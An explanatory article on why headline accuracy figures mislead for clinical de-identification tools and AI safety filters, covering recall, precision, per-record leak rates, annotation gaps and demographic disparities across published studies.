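# What accuracy percentages hide: failure rates in de-identification and AI safety filters

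## Accuracy figures and the claims made from them

De-identification means removing or altering details in personal data so that the data no longer readily identify a person. Hospitals do this before they give patients' notes to researchers. There are too many notes to check each one by hand, so software does much of it, and vendors often summarize its performance as a single percentage. Developers of AI systems quote similar percentages for safety filters, the programs that block harmful requests and harmful answers. Even when such a figure is true, a buyer may still know very little about what the tool lets through.

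A redaction tool that a vendor sells to a hospital as "95% accurate" might find 95 of every 100 names, dates and record numbers, which is the obvious reading of the claim. But it could equally be the tool in this table, which a tester ran on 100,000 words of notes, including 4,000 that belong to an identifier.

| | Tool removes the word | Tool leaves the word |
|---|---|---|
| Word is identifying | 3,000 (true positives) | 1,000 (false negatives) |
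| Word is harmless | 4,000 (false positives) | 92,000 (true negatives) |

The usual measures all come from these four cells:

- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct: 95,000 of 100,000, or 95%.
- Recall is the share of identifying words that the tool catches: 3,000 of 4,000, or 75%.
- The miss rate is one minus recall, here 25%.
- Precision is the share of removed words that really were identifying: 3,000 of 7,000, or 43%.
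- The false positive rate is the share of harmless words that the tool wrongly removes: 4,000 of 96,000, or about 4%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR / (P + R), here 55%.

So the tool is 95% accurate, as advertised, but it has left 1,000 identifying words in the notes. Nearly all of the 95% comes from ordinary words that the tool correctly left alone, and a program that deleted nothing would be 96% accurate on the same notes.

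These proportions are realistic. *Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods in Deidentification of Electronic Health Records* reports that i2b2 2014, the standard test collection for this task, contains 28,867 identifiers among 805,118 words, or about one for every 28 words. For the same tool on the same sample, the vendor could also truthfully advertise that the tool leaves 96% of harmless words untouched, or that 99% of the words remaining in the notes are harmless.

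### Which percentage

Researchers who build these tools generally report recall and precision. Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues (2008), in *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, also reported "fall-out", another name for the false positive rate. How good a tool looks can depend on which measure is reported. *Improved de-identification of physician notes through integrative modeling* (2013) describes a program built for an ethics board that cared most about recall. On 220 discharge summaries, the program had 98% recall, 62% precision and an F1 of 76%. Against the seven teams in an earlier competition, it would have ranked first in recall and last in precision.

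F1 is the most common single score, but it doesn't show recall, the share of identifiers the tool catches, which a privacy officer most needs to know. In *TIDE 2.0*, Posada, Datta and Desai (2026) object that F1 treats a leaked identifier and a wrongly deleted clinical word as equal errors, even though the leak can be a reportable disclosure and the deletion deprives a researcher of some information. An F1 of 96% is compatible with any recall from about 92% to 100%, so the tool might miss no identifiers or as many as one in thirteen.

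Precision can also mislead by making a tool seem to damage the text more than it does. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, tested a combination of detectors that found 98.9% of the identifiers in a set of nursing notes. Its precision was only 54.3%, but it removed just 0.57% of the text that was not identifying. Precision was low because identifiers are so rare that even a modest number of false alarms comes close to the number of true finds. Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026), in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, avoid the problem by reporting recall beside the share of other text removed, which were 98.9% and 0.24% for their best model on Dutch hospital notes.

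Recall itself depends on what counts as finding an identifier. If a note contains "John Smith" and the tool deletes only "John", the evaluators must decide whether that counts. Posada and colleagues' tests of their Stanford tool produced seven valid recall figures, from 69% to 99%, depending on the scoring method and the notes used. On Stanford's own notes, the tool found 88% of identifiers at an overlap threshold of 80%, 90% at a threshold of 50%, and 99% when they counted characters and ignored whether the tool had assigned the right category. On notes from a second institution, the same three measures gave 77%, 82% and 95%. The 77% figure included an adjustment for differences in how the two collections marked where identifiers begin and end. Without that adjustment, it was 69%.

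The highest figures in that series are legitimate too, because the stricter rule counts a patient's name as missed if the tool erases it but labels it "doctor", even though no reader of the released note would see the name. The looser rules, however, can overstate how well a tool removes identifiers. *Agentic Tide 2.0 Alpha Release*, a documentation page from the same Stanford project, reports that another model's published recall of 99% to 100% on names, ID numbers and phone numbers was calculated by counting an identifier as found if the model caught any part of it.

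### What US health law asks for

A direct identifier, such as a full name or medical record number, identifies a person by itself, while quasi-identifiers, such as age, postcode and admission date, do so only in combination. The US health privacy rule, made under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996, covers both kinds and provides two methods for de-identifying data. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the rule, explains the methods in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*.

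Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier belonging to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The list includes names, phone numbers, record numbers and face photographs, and ends with "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". It also covers the most revealing quasi-identifiers, so the hospital keeps only the year of a date and at most the first three digits of a ZIP code. HHS cites estimates that full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code together single out over half of US residents, while birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04%.

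Safe Harbor's second condition is that the hospital must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. HHS reads "actual knowledge" narrowly, as clear and direct knowledge about the specific data, so having read studies of re-identification in general does not count.

Under Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical knowledge examines the data and determines that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify anyone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results. HHS requires no particular degree and sets no number for "very small". NCVHS's *Recommendations on De-identification of Protected Health Information under HIPAA* (2017), a letter from the committee that advises HHS on health data, reported no consensus on who counts as an expert or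 on what "very small" means. It also found that Safe Harbor was more common, partly because experts are scarce and expensive.

Neither Safe Harbor nor Expert Determination mentions a tool's accuracy. Safe Harbor requires the removal of every listed identifier that is recognisable as one, wherever it appears in the record, and makes no allowance for software that removes only most of them. Expert Determination concerns the chance of identifying a person, and a tool's recall is only one factor in that chance.

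A tool could also score 100% and fail the legal standard, or meet it with a much lower score, because accuracy tests don't always count the same identifiers as the law. Posada and colleagues left patients' professions out of their scoring because Safe Harbor does not name professions. But HHS gives the example of a free-text note saying that the patient is Executive Vice President of the state university, and says that the hospital must remove this information. Many tests also count doctors' names, which HIPAA does not explicitly require anyone to delete.

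The classification matters because the Privacy Rule no longer protects data that meet the de-identification standard. HHS describes the remaining risk in such data as very small but not zero.

### Safety filters, and how far the comparison goes

An AI safety filter is a classifier, often a small language model, that works alongside a main AI system. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which an input classifier checks the user's request before the main model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user receives it. Each compares the text with the developer's policy on subjects such as weapons or child abuse. If the classifier produces a score, the developer picks the threshold at which it blocks text. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

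The same measures apply to AI safety filters. A filter's recall is the share of harmful requests or answers that it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it blocks. Headline figures are risky for both de-identification and safety filtering because both involve looking for rare items in a large stream, so a system can have high accuracy and still miss many of them. A miss can also be irreversible, since nobody can take back a patient's name from a file that strangers have copied, or dangerous instructions from someone who has read them.

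The comparison is weaker in two places. First, some users of an AI system word their requests to defeat its filter, whereas a nurse writing a note is not trying to get a name past the redaction software. Results on disguised text give some idea of how much this could matter. In the model card for Privacy Filter, its free tool for finding personal details in text, OpenAI (2026) reports recall of 98% on a standard benchmark. On separate synthetic examples, recall was 63% where odd spacing broke up the identifiers and 67% where digits were written as words. Such formats appear occasionally and by accident in ordinary notes, but an adversary would use them every time. Recall on a fixed sample therefore predicts a redaction tool's performance reasonably well if the sample resembles the hospital's notes, but it is a much poorer guide to a filter whose opponents can look for whatever it misses.

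The second difference favours the filter, because its provider can study the requests that got through, retrain the classifier and protect every later conversation. A hospital cannot recall data it has published, and the danger from those data can grow even if they don't change, because a new dataset may supply the missing link to a name. NCVHS called de-identification a temporary state for this reason.

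This applies fully only to data that have left the custodian's control. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, discuss the secure environments in which British researchers work on patient notes. Researchers there usually have to report any identifier they find so that the custodian can correct it, and one leaked detail, such as part of a name, is rarely enough to identify anyone. Ford and colleagues judge the risk in that setting to be very low, based on a review of the literature and of governance practice. They did not test this by trying to attack such data, but it seems right that the same miss rate matters much less in a secure environment.

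### From test report to audit file

Test reports usually give the conditions behind an accuracy percentage, but announcements can omit some of them, as OpenAI's did for Privacy Filter. On a synthetic benchmark, the model card gives an F1 of 96.0% when the unit is the token (a word or piece of a word) and 92.6% when it is the whole identifier. On a set of synthetic medical and legal questions, without extra training, token-level F1 was 54.5%, partly because that set labels only the asker's own details. OpenAI's announcement gives the 96% without its unit and mentions the result on medical and legal questions only as the starting point for an improvement through fine-tuning.

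In the announcement, OpenAI also warns that the tool is not "a compliance certification" and recommends testing it on the user's own kind of text. When Burkin did roughly that, the untuned Privacy Filter found 32.9% of the identifiers in nursing notes and 28.8% in discharge summaries. A hospital that had relied on the 96% figure would still have about two-thirds of its identifiers in the file. OpenAI trained the tool on its own eight categories rather than HIPAA's list, so differing definitions probably explain some of the gap.

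Sales material can make stronger claims than the study it cites. *Can Zero-Shot Commercial API's Deliver Regulatory-Grade Clinical Text De-Identification?* (Kocaman, Santas and colleagues, 2025) compared four products on 48 clinical documents. The product from John Snow Labs, which employs all five authors, had an F1 score of 96%, and the other three scored 91%, 83% and 79%. Forty-eight documents is a small sample, and the abstract already describes the F1 score as "accuracy". John Snow Labs lists the study on its product page under the heading "Peer-reviewed, state-of-the-art accuracy", without giving the number of documents.

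Another John Snow Labs page, *Delivering Regulatory-Grade Automated Multimodal Medical Data De-Identification*, states that Expert Determination comes "with tolerance for errors below 1%". HHS sets no such tolerance. The sentence also conflates the errors a tool makes with the chance that someone identifies a patient. The scientific literature could not have supplied a threshold either. In *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record*, Meystre, Friedlin and colleagues (2010) asked "how good is enough?" and noted that the studies they reviewed had not assessed whether their scores were acceptable.

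The last step happens inside the buyer's organisation, when a compliance officer at the hypothetical hospital writes that the notes were "de-identified under HIPAA using a validated tool (95% accuracy)". This claim omits the measure, the matching rule, the test notes and the software version, and a figure about words now appears to be about patients. Expert Determination offers some protection because the expert's methods and results must be kept on file. In 2017, NCVHS asked HHS to require similar records whichever route a hospital takes. It had heard that analysis of the particular dataset was generally weak or lacking under Safe Harbor, and that practitioners did not understand the "actual knowledge" condition well or comply with it.

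An audit can be much more informative than an accuracy figure. Hellemans and colleagues report that the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had outside auditors examine the output of its redaction software, Philter. The auditors found no remaining identifiers in the 17 HIPAA categories other than dates, and estimated that fewer than 0.025% of patients were at risk through dates the software had shifted. These findings concern patients in a particular body of notes, and based on them UCSF has opened more than 130 million notes to over 600 researchers.

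The external audit that certified Philter tested UCSF's installation on UCSF's notes, so the certification does not transfer to other hospitals along with the software. UCSF warns institutions that request its UCSFPhilter program that some identifiers may remain in the output and that they are responsible for handling it safely. When Burkin ran an open version of Philter at its default settings on nursing notes from a Boston hospital, it missed 8.5% of the identifiers.

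## Missed identifiers and exposed records

A de-identification tool with 95% recall misses 5% of identifiers. Hospitals release whole notes, and a typical note contains many identifiers, so the share of notes that still contain at least one is usually much larger than 5%. A single remaining name may be enough to expose a patient.

### From identifiers to records

Suppose a tool misses each identifier with probability m, so it catches each with probability 1 − m. Suppose also that the misses are independent, meaning that missing one identifier makes the tool neither more nor less likely to miss another. The chance that it catches all n identifiers in a record is then (1 − m)^n. The chance that the record keeps at least one residual, an identifier that survives de-identification, is

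1 − (1 − m)^n

De-identification that misses 5% of identifiers leaves at least one in about 56% of records that had 16. For records with 53, the average in a set of paediatric oncology notes, the figure is about 93%.

| Recall | 1 identifier per record | 5 identifiers | 16 identifiers | 53 identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 23% | 56% | 93% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 15% | 41% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 5% |

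By the same formula, a hospital that wants to leave 95% of its records clean needs a recall of about 99.7% if each record has 16 identifiers, and 99.9% if each has 53. Shorter records need much lower recall. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026), a study of search-engine queries, calculates that a recall of 88.14% would meet its risk threshold if a query contains a single identifier. A note with 16 identifiers would need about 99.2% to meet the same threshold.

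Some clinical notes are so short that they contain few identifiers, which lowers the chance that software leaves one in. *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (2008) reports that software missed 78 identifiers in 1,836 nursing notes. Its estimated recall was only 94%, but at most about 4% of the notes kept an identifier, because the notes averaged fewer than one each.

Independence is a strong assumption. Without it, an average miss rate of 5% with 16 identifiers per record could leave anywhere from 5% to 80% of records with at least one missed identifier. The low end occurs if the tool misses every identifier in a few records and none in the rest, and the high end if no record has more than one miss. Real misses tend to cluster to some degree, since a tool that misses an unusual surname in one sentence will often miss it in the next. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents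 Sent to External LLMs* (2026) accounts for this clustering by resampling whole documents instead of single identifiers when it estimates the uncertainty of its recall figures.

### The Morpheus evaluation

In *Morpheus*, Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues (2026) report results both by identifier and by record for a Greek tool of the same name that they developed. The tool runs on a hospital's own computer and replaces identifiers with realistic invented ones. Because Greek privacy law makes real notes hard to share, they tested it on 500 discharge notes written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model, 300 from cardiac surgery and 100 each from cardiology and nephrology. The patients were fictional, but the hospitals were real and the layouts followed authentic Greek documents. Two clinicians independently corrected the labels on every note and agreed almost perfectly.

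The notes contained 7,937 identifiers, about 16 each. Morpheus removed 7,666 of them (96.59%, with a 95% confidence interval from 96.2% to 97.0%). An identifier counted as removed only if no part of it remained. The removal rate was 98.5% for direct identifiers, which here included addresses and telephone numbers, and 93.4% for quasi-identifiers. Yet 210 of the 500 notes (42.0%) still contained at least one identifier or part of one.

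The formula gives nearly the same answer. With a miss rate of 3.41% and 15.9 identifiers per note, it predicts that 42.4% of notes will still contain at least one identifier. The match seems to be largely a coincidence, so it isn't good evidence that the misses were independent.

Most of the residuals were the names and addresses of hospitals, usually in the letterhead. For residuals about institutions alone, the formula predicts about 166 affected notes, and the actual number was 180. Most notes name only one hospital, so these residuals rarely occurred in the same note. For residuals linked to the patient, the formula predicts about 67 affected notes, but the actual number was 52 because some notes contained several. The two errors nearly cancel in the total.

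The letterhead misses also depended on the hospital's name. Morpheus did not recognise the short brand names of two institutions and left them intact 22 times. In another 11 cases it removed an institution's acronym but left all or part of the full name beside it. A hospital with a letterhead like these might find a residual identifier in nearly every note it processed. But of the 320 notes that kept no trace of an institution, only 30 (9%) kept any other identifier. The 42% average across hospitals could therefore be a poor forecast for any one of them.

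### What survived in the Greek notes

Rorris and colleagues classified all 271 residuals, which makes it possible to see what the 3.41% consisted of.

| What survived | Number | Share of residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's name in its letterhead | 139 | 51.3% |
| Hospital's address in its letterhead | 58 | 21.4% |
| Name of a referring hospital | 2 | 0.7% |
| Partial date, usually a month and year in the patient's history | 55 | 20.3% |
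| Fragment of the patient's home address | 14 | 5.2% |
| Relative's telephone number | 2 | 0.7% |
| Companion's surname | 1 | 0.4% |

Institutions accounted for 73.4% of the identifiers left in the notes. Only 52 notes (10.4%) still contained anything linked to the patient, and three (0.6%) contained a complete patient-linked identifier, such as a relative's telephone number. No note contained the patient's own full name, date of birth, telephone number, social security number or hospital number.

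Morpheus left a residual in 42% of notes, more than ten times the 3% or so that a reader might infer from the 96.59% figure. But saying that these notes "leaked" may lead readers to imagine hundreds of exposed names, and the exposure was milder than that. The breakdown of residuals is more useful than either percentage to a hospital deciding whether to use the tool, because it shows what could be fixed. If the developers updated Morpheus to recognise the letterheads it missed, the share of notes with a residual would fall to about 10%.

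Rorris and colleagues point out that the US Safe Harbor rule would not require removing the hospital's name and address, but a hospital is still a quasi-identifier, and 22 notes kept both an institutional detail and something linked to the patient. Three of the notes that kept part of the home address also kept the house number. The companion's surname was the feminine form of the patient's family name, so it revealed that name to anyone who reads Greek.

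The notes were also synthetic, and Rorris and colleagues acknowledge that tools can do better on synthetic text than on real notes. The senior author, who settled disagreements between the two clinicians, had helped develop the program. However, the figures may understate how well Morpheus performs in ordinary use, because they cover only the automatic removal and not the second checking layer and human review that normally follow.

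### Characters, words, documents and patients

Evaluators also count characters, a smaller unit than identifiers or notes. Rorris and colleagues compare their result with that of Wiest and colleagues (2025), who used a language model to redact 250 German clinical letters and reported that it removed 99.2% of identifying characters. This figure is not directly comparable with 96.59%, because short identifiers contribute few characters to the total and partial removal raises the score. If each letter had 250 identifying characters, the remaining 0.8% would average two characters per letter. This could be a two-digit house number in every letter, or a 50-character name and address in one letter out of 25.

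The two studies also looked for different identifiers. Wiest and colleagues targeted the patient's name, date of birth, identification number and address, but not institutions or dates of care. Those last two categories account for 254 of the 271 residuals in the Greek notes, so only 17 would have counted under the German study's definition.

Many published figures count tokens, which are roughly words. Norgeot, Muenzen and colleagues (2020) report in *Protected Health Information filter (Philter)* that UCSF's redaction software caught 99.46% of identifying tokens in 2,000 of the hospital's notes and 99.92% in the i2b2 2014 test collection. In the UCSF notes, it missed six tokens of patients' names. All six came from one patient's six-word name, which appeared twice in the same note. Each time, the software removed three of the words and left three, which Norgeot and colleagues think would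 probably not be enough to recover the name. This failure can be counted as six tokens, two mentions, one note or one patient, and the token count makes it look more widespread than it was.

Counting by word instead of by identifier can make little difference. Morpheus removed 96.72% of identifying words and 96.59% of identifiers. Counting by document or by person changes the result much more.

In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) report missed identifiers by mention, letter and patient for the same output. They combined 13 detectors, removed whatever any of them flagged, and tested the result on German clinical letters in which they had inserted invented names. One of 2,800 mentions of a person survived, affecting one of 400 letters and one of 270 patients. When they counted every type of identifier the system was supposed to replace, 9.5% of letters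 and 13.3% of patients still had at least one left. Both figures exclude dates, which the system left in place by design. The rate is higher for patients because some have more than one letter, and each letter is another chance for a miss.

On 1,268 legal judgments, the same combination caught 99.58% of the words in people's names, but 47 judgments (3.7%) still contained a name.

When a hospital releases a patient's whole history, the risk of exposure depends on the total number of identifiers in all of that patient's notes. At 99% recall, a single note with 16 identifiers has a 15% chance of keeping at least one. For a patient with ten such notes, the chance rises to 80%, assuming independence. It is probably lower in practice, because the same names and addresses recur across the notes and a tool that recognises them once will usually recognise them again.

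Document-level leak rates have a weakness too, because they rise with the length of the document even if the tool works equally well on every identifier. A rate measured on long discharge summaries is therefore not comparable with one measured on short messages. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* reports recall beside the leak rate for this reason, since its documents contain about 26 to 30 relevant values on average and its short texts about one.

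The share of documents with a missed identifier can also be so high that it no longer distinguishes a bad system from a better one. *LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026) tested redaction on images of 500 pages from invoices, letters, emails and other business documents, with an average of 23.9 identifiers per page. A tool for cropping and enlarging the image nearly tripled the F1 score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for locating identifiers, from 9% to 25%. With the tool, GPT-5.5 was the best system tested, but it still missed at least one name, contact detail or reference number on 96.8% of the pages that had any.

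That test required an exact match in both position and category, so its results make the pages look somewhat worse than they would to a reader. But the F1 for location was only 25%, so most of the failures can't have been errors of category alone.

### All-or-nothing recall

In *A unified framework for evaluating the risk of re-identification*, Scaiano, Middleton and colleagues (2016) proposed a remedy for the gap between counting identifiers and counting documents. They argued that for direct identifiers, an evaluator should give a document credit only if the tool catches every instance. If a patient's surname appears ten times and the tool catches nine, ordinary recall is 90%, but all-or-nothing recall for that document is zero because the surname is still readable.

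In one worked example, patients' surnames appear 250 times across 100 documents. A tool catches 230 of them, so ordinary recall is 92%. If the 20 misses fall in 20 different documents, only 80 documents have no missed surnames, and all-or-nothing recall is 80%. The risk to a patient is then 20%, rather than the 8% implied by ordinary recall.

The difference between ordinary and all-or-nothing recall was much larger on real test data. Scaiano and colleagues ran a rule-based tool on the notes from a 2006 de-identification competition. Ordinary recall was 84% for ID numbers, 79% for names and 80% for all direct identifiers together. All-or-nothing recall was 60%, 36% and 19% respectively. Adding more types of identifier barely changes ordinary recall, but it gives the tool more chances to miss something in each document, so all-or-nothing recall can only fall or stay the same.

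This approach also needs a weaker independence assumption. For each type of identifier i, the evaluator measures all-or-nothing recall rᵢ directly, so any clustering of repeated names within a document is already in the figure. If wᵢ is the share of documents in which that type appears, the chance that a document leaks at least one direct identifier is

1 − ∏(1 − wᵢ(1 − rᵢ))

where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the types together. Independence now has to hold only between types, for example between names and telephone numbers.

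Scaiano and colleagues assumed that quasi-identifiers identify a patient only if at least two different ones survive in the same document. They estimated the chance of this from ordinary recall, treating all the misses as independent. For the competition notes, their formula predicted that 46.7% of documents would leak two or more, but the observed share was 37.0%. This tests independence more directly than the match in the Greek study does, and it shows that the assumption overestimated the share of such documents by about a quarter.

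The main objection to all-or-nothing recall is that it treats any surviving direct identifier as a successful re-identification. Scaiano and colleagues concede that a leaked "James" does not identify a particular patient, but they defend the assumption as deliberately cautious. Their full method then lowers the risk estimate to account for the difficulty of telling a real leftover name from the invented ones around it, and for the chance that nobody tries to identify the patients.

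These adjustments can outweigh the stricter counting. On 120 notes from the University of Michigan, the tool missed 2.4% of direct identifiers and 12.4% of quasi-identifiers, but the estimated probabilities of re-identification were only 0.74% and 0.22%. Those estimates depend on a checklist used to judge how likely an attack is, and on an assumption that a reader would spot only one leftover identifier in ten. Several of the researchers, including the company's founder, had a financial interest in Privacy Analytics, which sells de-identification software. The all-or-nothing count doesn't depend on the checklist or the one-in-ten assumption, so a buyer can ask for it separately.

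### The cost of removing too much

Whatever unit recall is measured in, a tool can reach 100% by deleting the whole document. For this reason, Rorris and colleagues treat over-redaction, the removal or alteration of content that should have stayed, as a main result alongside recall. They marked 6,747 items that had to stay unchanged, such as diagnoses, drug names, laboratory values and section headings. Morpheus altered or removed 190 of them (2.82%).

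Morpheus preserved more than 99% of diagnoses and procedures, but it lost about 6% of drug names and 20% of eponyms, the medical terms that contain a person's name. Both resemble the names it is supposed to remove. Because Morpheus substitutes invented details instead of leaving a blank, a researcher may not notice the error, and a made-up surname in place of an eponym can look like a medical term that doesn't exist. The program never replaced one drug with another, because it draws its substitutes only from lists of names and places.

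Wiest and colleagues reported that their system wrongly removed 2.4% of characters. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 2.82% because it is a percentage of all the characters in the letters. Rorris and colleagues note that such a large denominator necessarily makes the result small.

More aggressive removal can also delete text that should be kept. The 13 detectors that Maier and colleagues combined left only one name in the German letters, but they also removed 13% of the words that were not identifiers. In a collection of e-mails, they caught 99.1% of the words in people's names but removed 38% of the other words.

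A single accuracy figure can hide the tradeoff between missing identifiers and removing harmless text. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) tested several tools on 2,000 hospital discharge summaries. The language model Llama 3.3 and a modified version of Presidio, Microsoft's open-source redaction tool, were both 98% accurate. Presidio missed about four times as many identifying words as Llama, but Llama wrongly removed more than twice as many harmless ones.

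Wrongly removed words also differ in importance. For three systems on each of two collections, Aghakasiri and colleagues drew 500 wrongly removed items and had a computer scientist and a physician judge whether each removal changed clinically relevant information. On referral letters to rheumatologists, 18% of Llama's errors did, compared with only 3% of those from a combination of Presidio and the model ClinicalBERT. But the combination made about twelve times as many errors, so it probably did more clinical damage overall. On the discharge summaries, the share ranged from 50% to 89% across systems, and physicians rated most of the relevant changes as high in clinical impact.

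## What a test set leaves out

Testers measure recall against a gold standard, a set of notes in which people have already marked the identifiers. The figure can be correct and still mislead a hospital if most of the marked identifiers are easy to find, if the people marking them overlooked some, or if the hospital's own notes differ from the test notes.

### Averages dominated by dates

*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested de-identification on 100 paediatric oncology notes from Texas Children's Hospital in Houston. (PHI is protected health information, the data that HIPAA covers.) Three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. The paper mainly compared eight large language models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with two programs built for de-identification, Stanford's TiDE and OpenMed PII. The best language models,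 given instructions that listed only HIPAA's 18 categories, found 96% to 98% of the identifiers, while OpenMed PII found 80% and TiDE 76%.

Dates made up 72.1% of the marked identifiers, and names made up another 22.3%. A program that removed every date and name but nothing else would have a recall of 94.4%, even though it left every phone number, record number and address in the notes.

The language models did much worse on "other unique ID", the category for identifying codes and details that HIPAA doesn't list individually. The four models with the best F1 scores found only 50% to 78% of these. TiDE found every medical record number, but only 47.9% of phone numbers and 15.7% of other unique IDs. Other unique IDs and geographic details together made up only 3.7% of the marked identifiers, so a model could miss half of them and its overall recall would fall by less than two percentage points.

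TiDE normally also uses a list of each patient's known details. Palacios and colleagues turned this feature off so that every system had the same input, and they acknowledge that their results therefore understate how well TiDE performs in production.

Testers can limit the influence of common categories by calculating a macro-average, which is the mean of the recall for each category. In *SHIELD* (Posada, Datta and colleagues, 2026), a small model that hospitals can run themselves found 88% of all identifiers in 1,381 varied Stanford notes, but its macro-average over nine categories was 81%. Even the macro-average hides the weakest category, locations, of which the model found only 55%. None of the four large language models in the same study found more than 66% of locations.

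The figure for a single category can be just as uninformative. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine systems on 3,650 records from a group of National Health Service hospitals in Oxford. The records contained 6,901 names, but only 31 belonged to patients and the rest to health professionals. A tool could miss every patient's name and still have a recall of more than 99% on names.

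### Local names and abbreviations

Palacios and colleagues examined the 211 identifiers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed with the basic instructions. Of these, 61 were local to the institution: 38 abbreviations of institutions' names, 15 names of buildings or facilities, and 8 department or clinic codes. The hospital's staff write "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital, but to a model it looks like one of the many medical abbreviations in the notes, and HIPAA's list of categories doesn't identify it as a hospital's name.

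When they added instructions that named the main kinds of local identifier and gave examples, the model caught 48 of the 61. They conclude that it had lacked information about what to remove, rather than the ability to find it. Overall recall rose only from 95.8% to 97.5%, so a buyer comparing headline figures could overlook the improvement. Precision fell from 88.1% to 80.7%. Adding instructions about what to leave alone raised precision to 82.9% but lowered recall to 96.9%.

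The researchers wrote the extra instructions after studying errors in these same 100 notes, so the gain on new notes may be smaller. With the instructions, recall rose by about two points for Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.5 but fell by 14 points for MiniMax M2.5.

Local identifiers also help explain why the misses were concentrated in some notes. DeepSeek V3.2 had a recall of 98.3%, and the notes averaged 53 identifiers each. If its misses had been independent, about 40% of notes would have had no misses, but the actual share was about 60%. Some notes had few identifiers to miss, and the notes with the lowest recall were full of local names.

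De-identification also misses many names of places and organisations in other kinds of record. *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)* reports recall of 92% to 100% on names, addresses and phone numbers, but only 61% to 62% on hospitals and early learning centres. The two lower figures are imprecise because they come from just 69 examples.

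### Identifiers the annotators missed

The language models in the Houston study also removed 414 identifiers that the annotators had not marked. The scoring software counted these as false positives, but many were operating-room codes, abbreviations for the hospital and names of its buildings. The annotators had missed them even though their training covered local identifiers.

An expert checked 49 of these instances, covering 22 terms, and confirmed that all 49 were identifiers. Palacios and colleagues then marked every occurrence of the 22 terms in the ten notes where the models and the annotators disagreed most. This added 227 identifiers to the 1,531 already marked.

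With the basic instructions, Sonnet's recall on those ten notes fell from 97.2% to 84.7% solely because the answers used to score it were corrected. These figures imply that it had left nearly all of the 227 newly marked identifiers in the text. With the instructions about local names, its recall against the corrected answers was 98.0%.

The gaps also affected which version of the instructions looked best. The basic instructions had the highest F1 when scored against the original answers, partly because testers counted correct removals by the fuller instructions as mistakes. The fuller instructions scored highest once the answers were corrected. A hospital relying on the original answers might have chosen the version that left more identifiers in its notes.

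Palacios and colleagues deliberately picked the ten notes with the largest disagreement, so the fall of 12.5 points is not an estimate for all 100. They also took the candidates from the models' own output, which favours the models and leaves out of the answers any identifier that both the models and the annotators missed. The expert did not check all 414 instances. If all of them are genuine, the annotators missed at least 7% of the identifiers in the collection. The results come from one hospital, and others may use more or less local shorthand.

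Readers could also dispute whether these omissions were errors. Rorris and colleagues read Safe Harbor as allowing a hospital's name to stay, but Palacios and colleagues argue that local names fall under the rule's catch-all category. They add that a named specialist facility, a rare diagnosis and a date of treatment could together identify a child with cancer. That risk seems a good reason to remove the names in this setting, whichever reading of the law is right. But someone who reads the rule more narrowly would count fewer annotation errors.

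Having two people mark every note can catch lapses of attention, but both readers may still miss the same identifiers, even when their agreement is high. In the Oxford study, two clinicians marked records separately, and every discrepancy arose because one of them had not noticed an identifying word. Once someone pointed it out, they always agreed. The Houston annotators worked by consensus and did not mark notes independently, so Palacios and colleagues could not calculate an agreement score. The score might have been high anyway, because the annotators tended to overlook the same kinds of local term.

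### Whose names tools miss

A tool with high overall recall can also protect some groups of patients less well than others. *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) tested nine tools on 100 templates made from real hospital discharge records. It filled copies of each template with names from 16 sets, which differed by gender, the racial or ethnic group most associated with the name in US data, popularity, and the decade in which the name was popular. Every set of names appeared in the same templates, so differences in recall across the resulting 16,000 notes could be attributed to the names.

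Gender made little difference to how reliably the tools found names, but race and the popularity of the name mattered more. The commercial services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google all found names associated with white and Hispanic people more reliably than those associated with Black and Asian people. Averaged over the nine tools, recall was higher for the rarest names associated with white people than for moderately common names associated with Asian people.

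Xiao and colleagues measured inequality by taking the gap between each group's recall and the recall for all groups together, and then averaging the gaps. A tool's overall recall was a poor guide to this measure:

| Tool | Recall on all names | Average gap by race |
|---|---|---|
| flair | 97.4% | 0.6 points |
| NeuroNER | 94.4% | 4.5 points |
| Amazon | 92.5% | 2.2 points |
| Philter | 79.4% | 0.0 points |

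NeuroNER had the third-highest recall of the nine tools and the largest racial gap. Philter's recall was equal across groups, but it missed about a fifth of names in every group, so equal recall alone doesn't show that a tool works well.

The names that the tools missed most often tended to be ones that are also ordinary English words or places. The two with the lowest recall both had the first name "An", and "Cleveland Spikes" had the fifth lowest. This overlap does not seem to explain the racial gap. When the researchers used only first names with another meaning in English, such as "Faith", "Prince" and "Young", the groups still ranked in much the same order for most tools.

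Further training on clinical notes containing names from all 16 sets raised NeuroNER's recall from 95.3% to 97.8% and reduced its average racial gap from 4.4 to 1.9 points. When the same notes contained only the most popular names, recall fell to 86.5% and the gap grew to 6.5 points. So adding training data without varying the names could make the tool worse.

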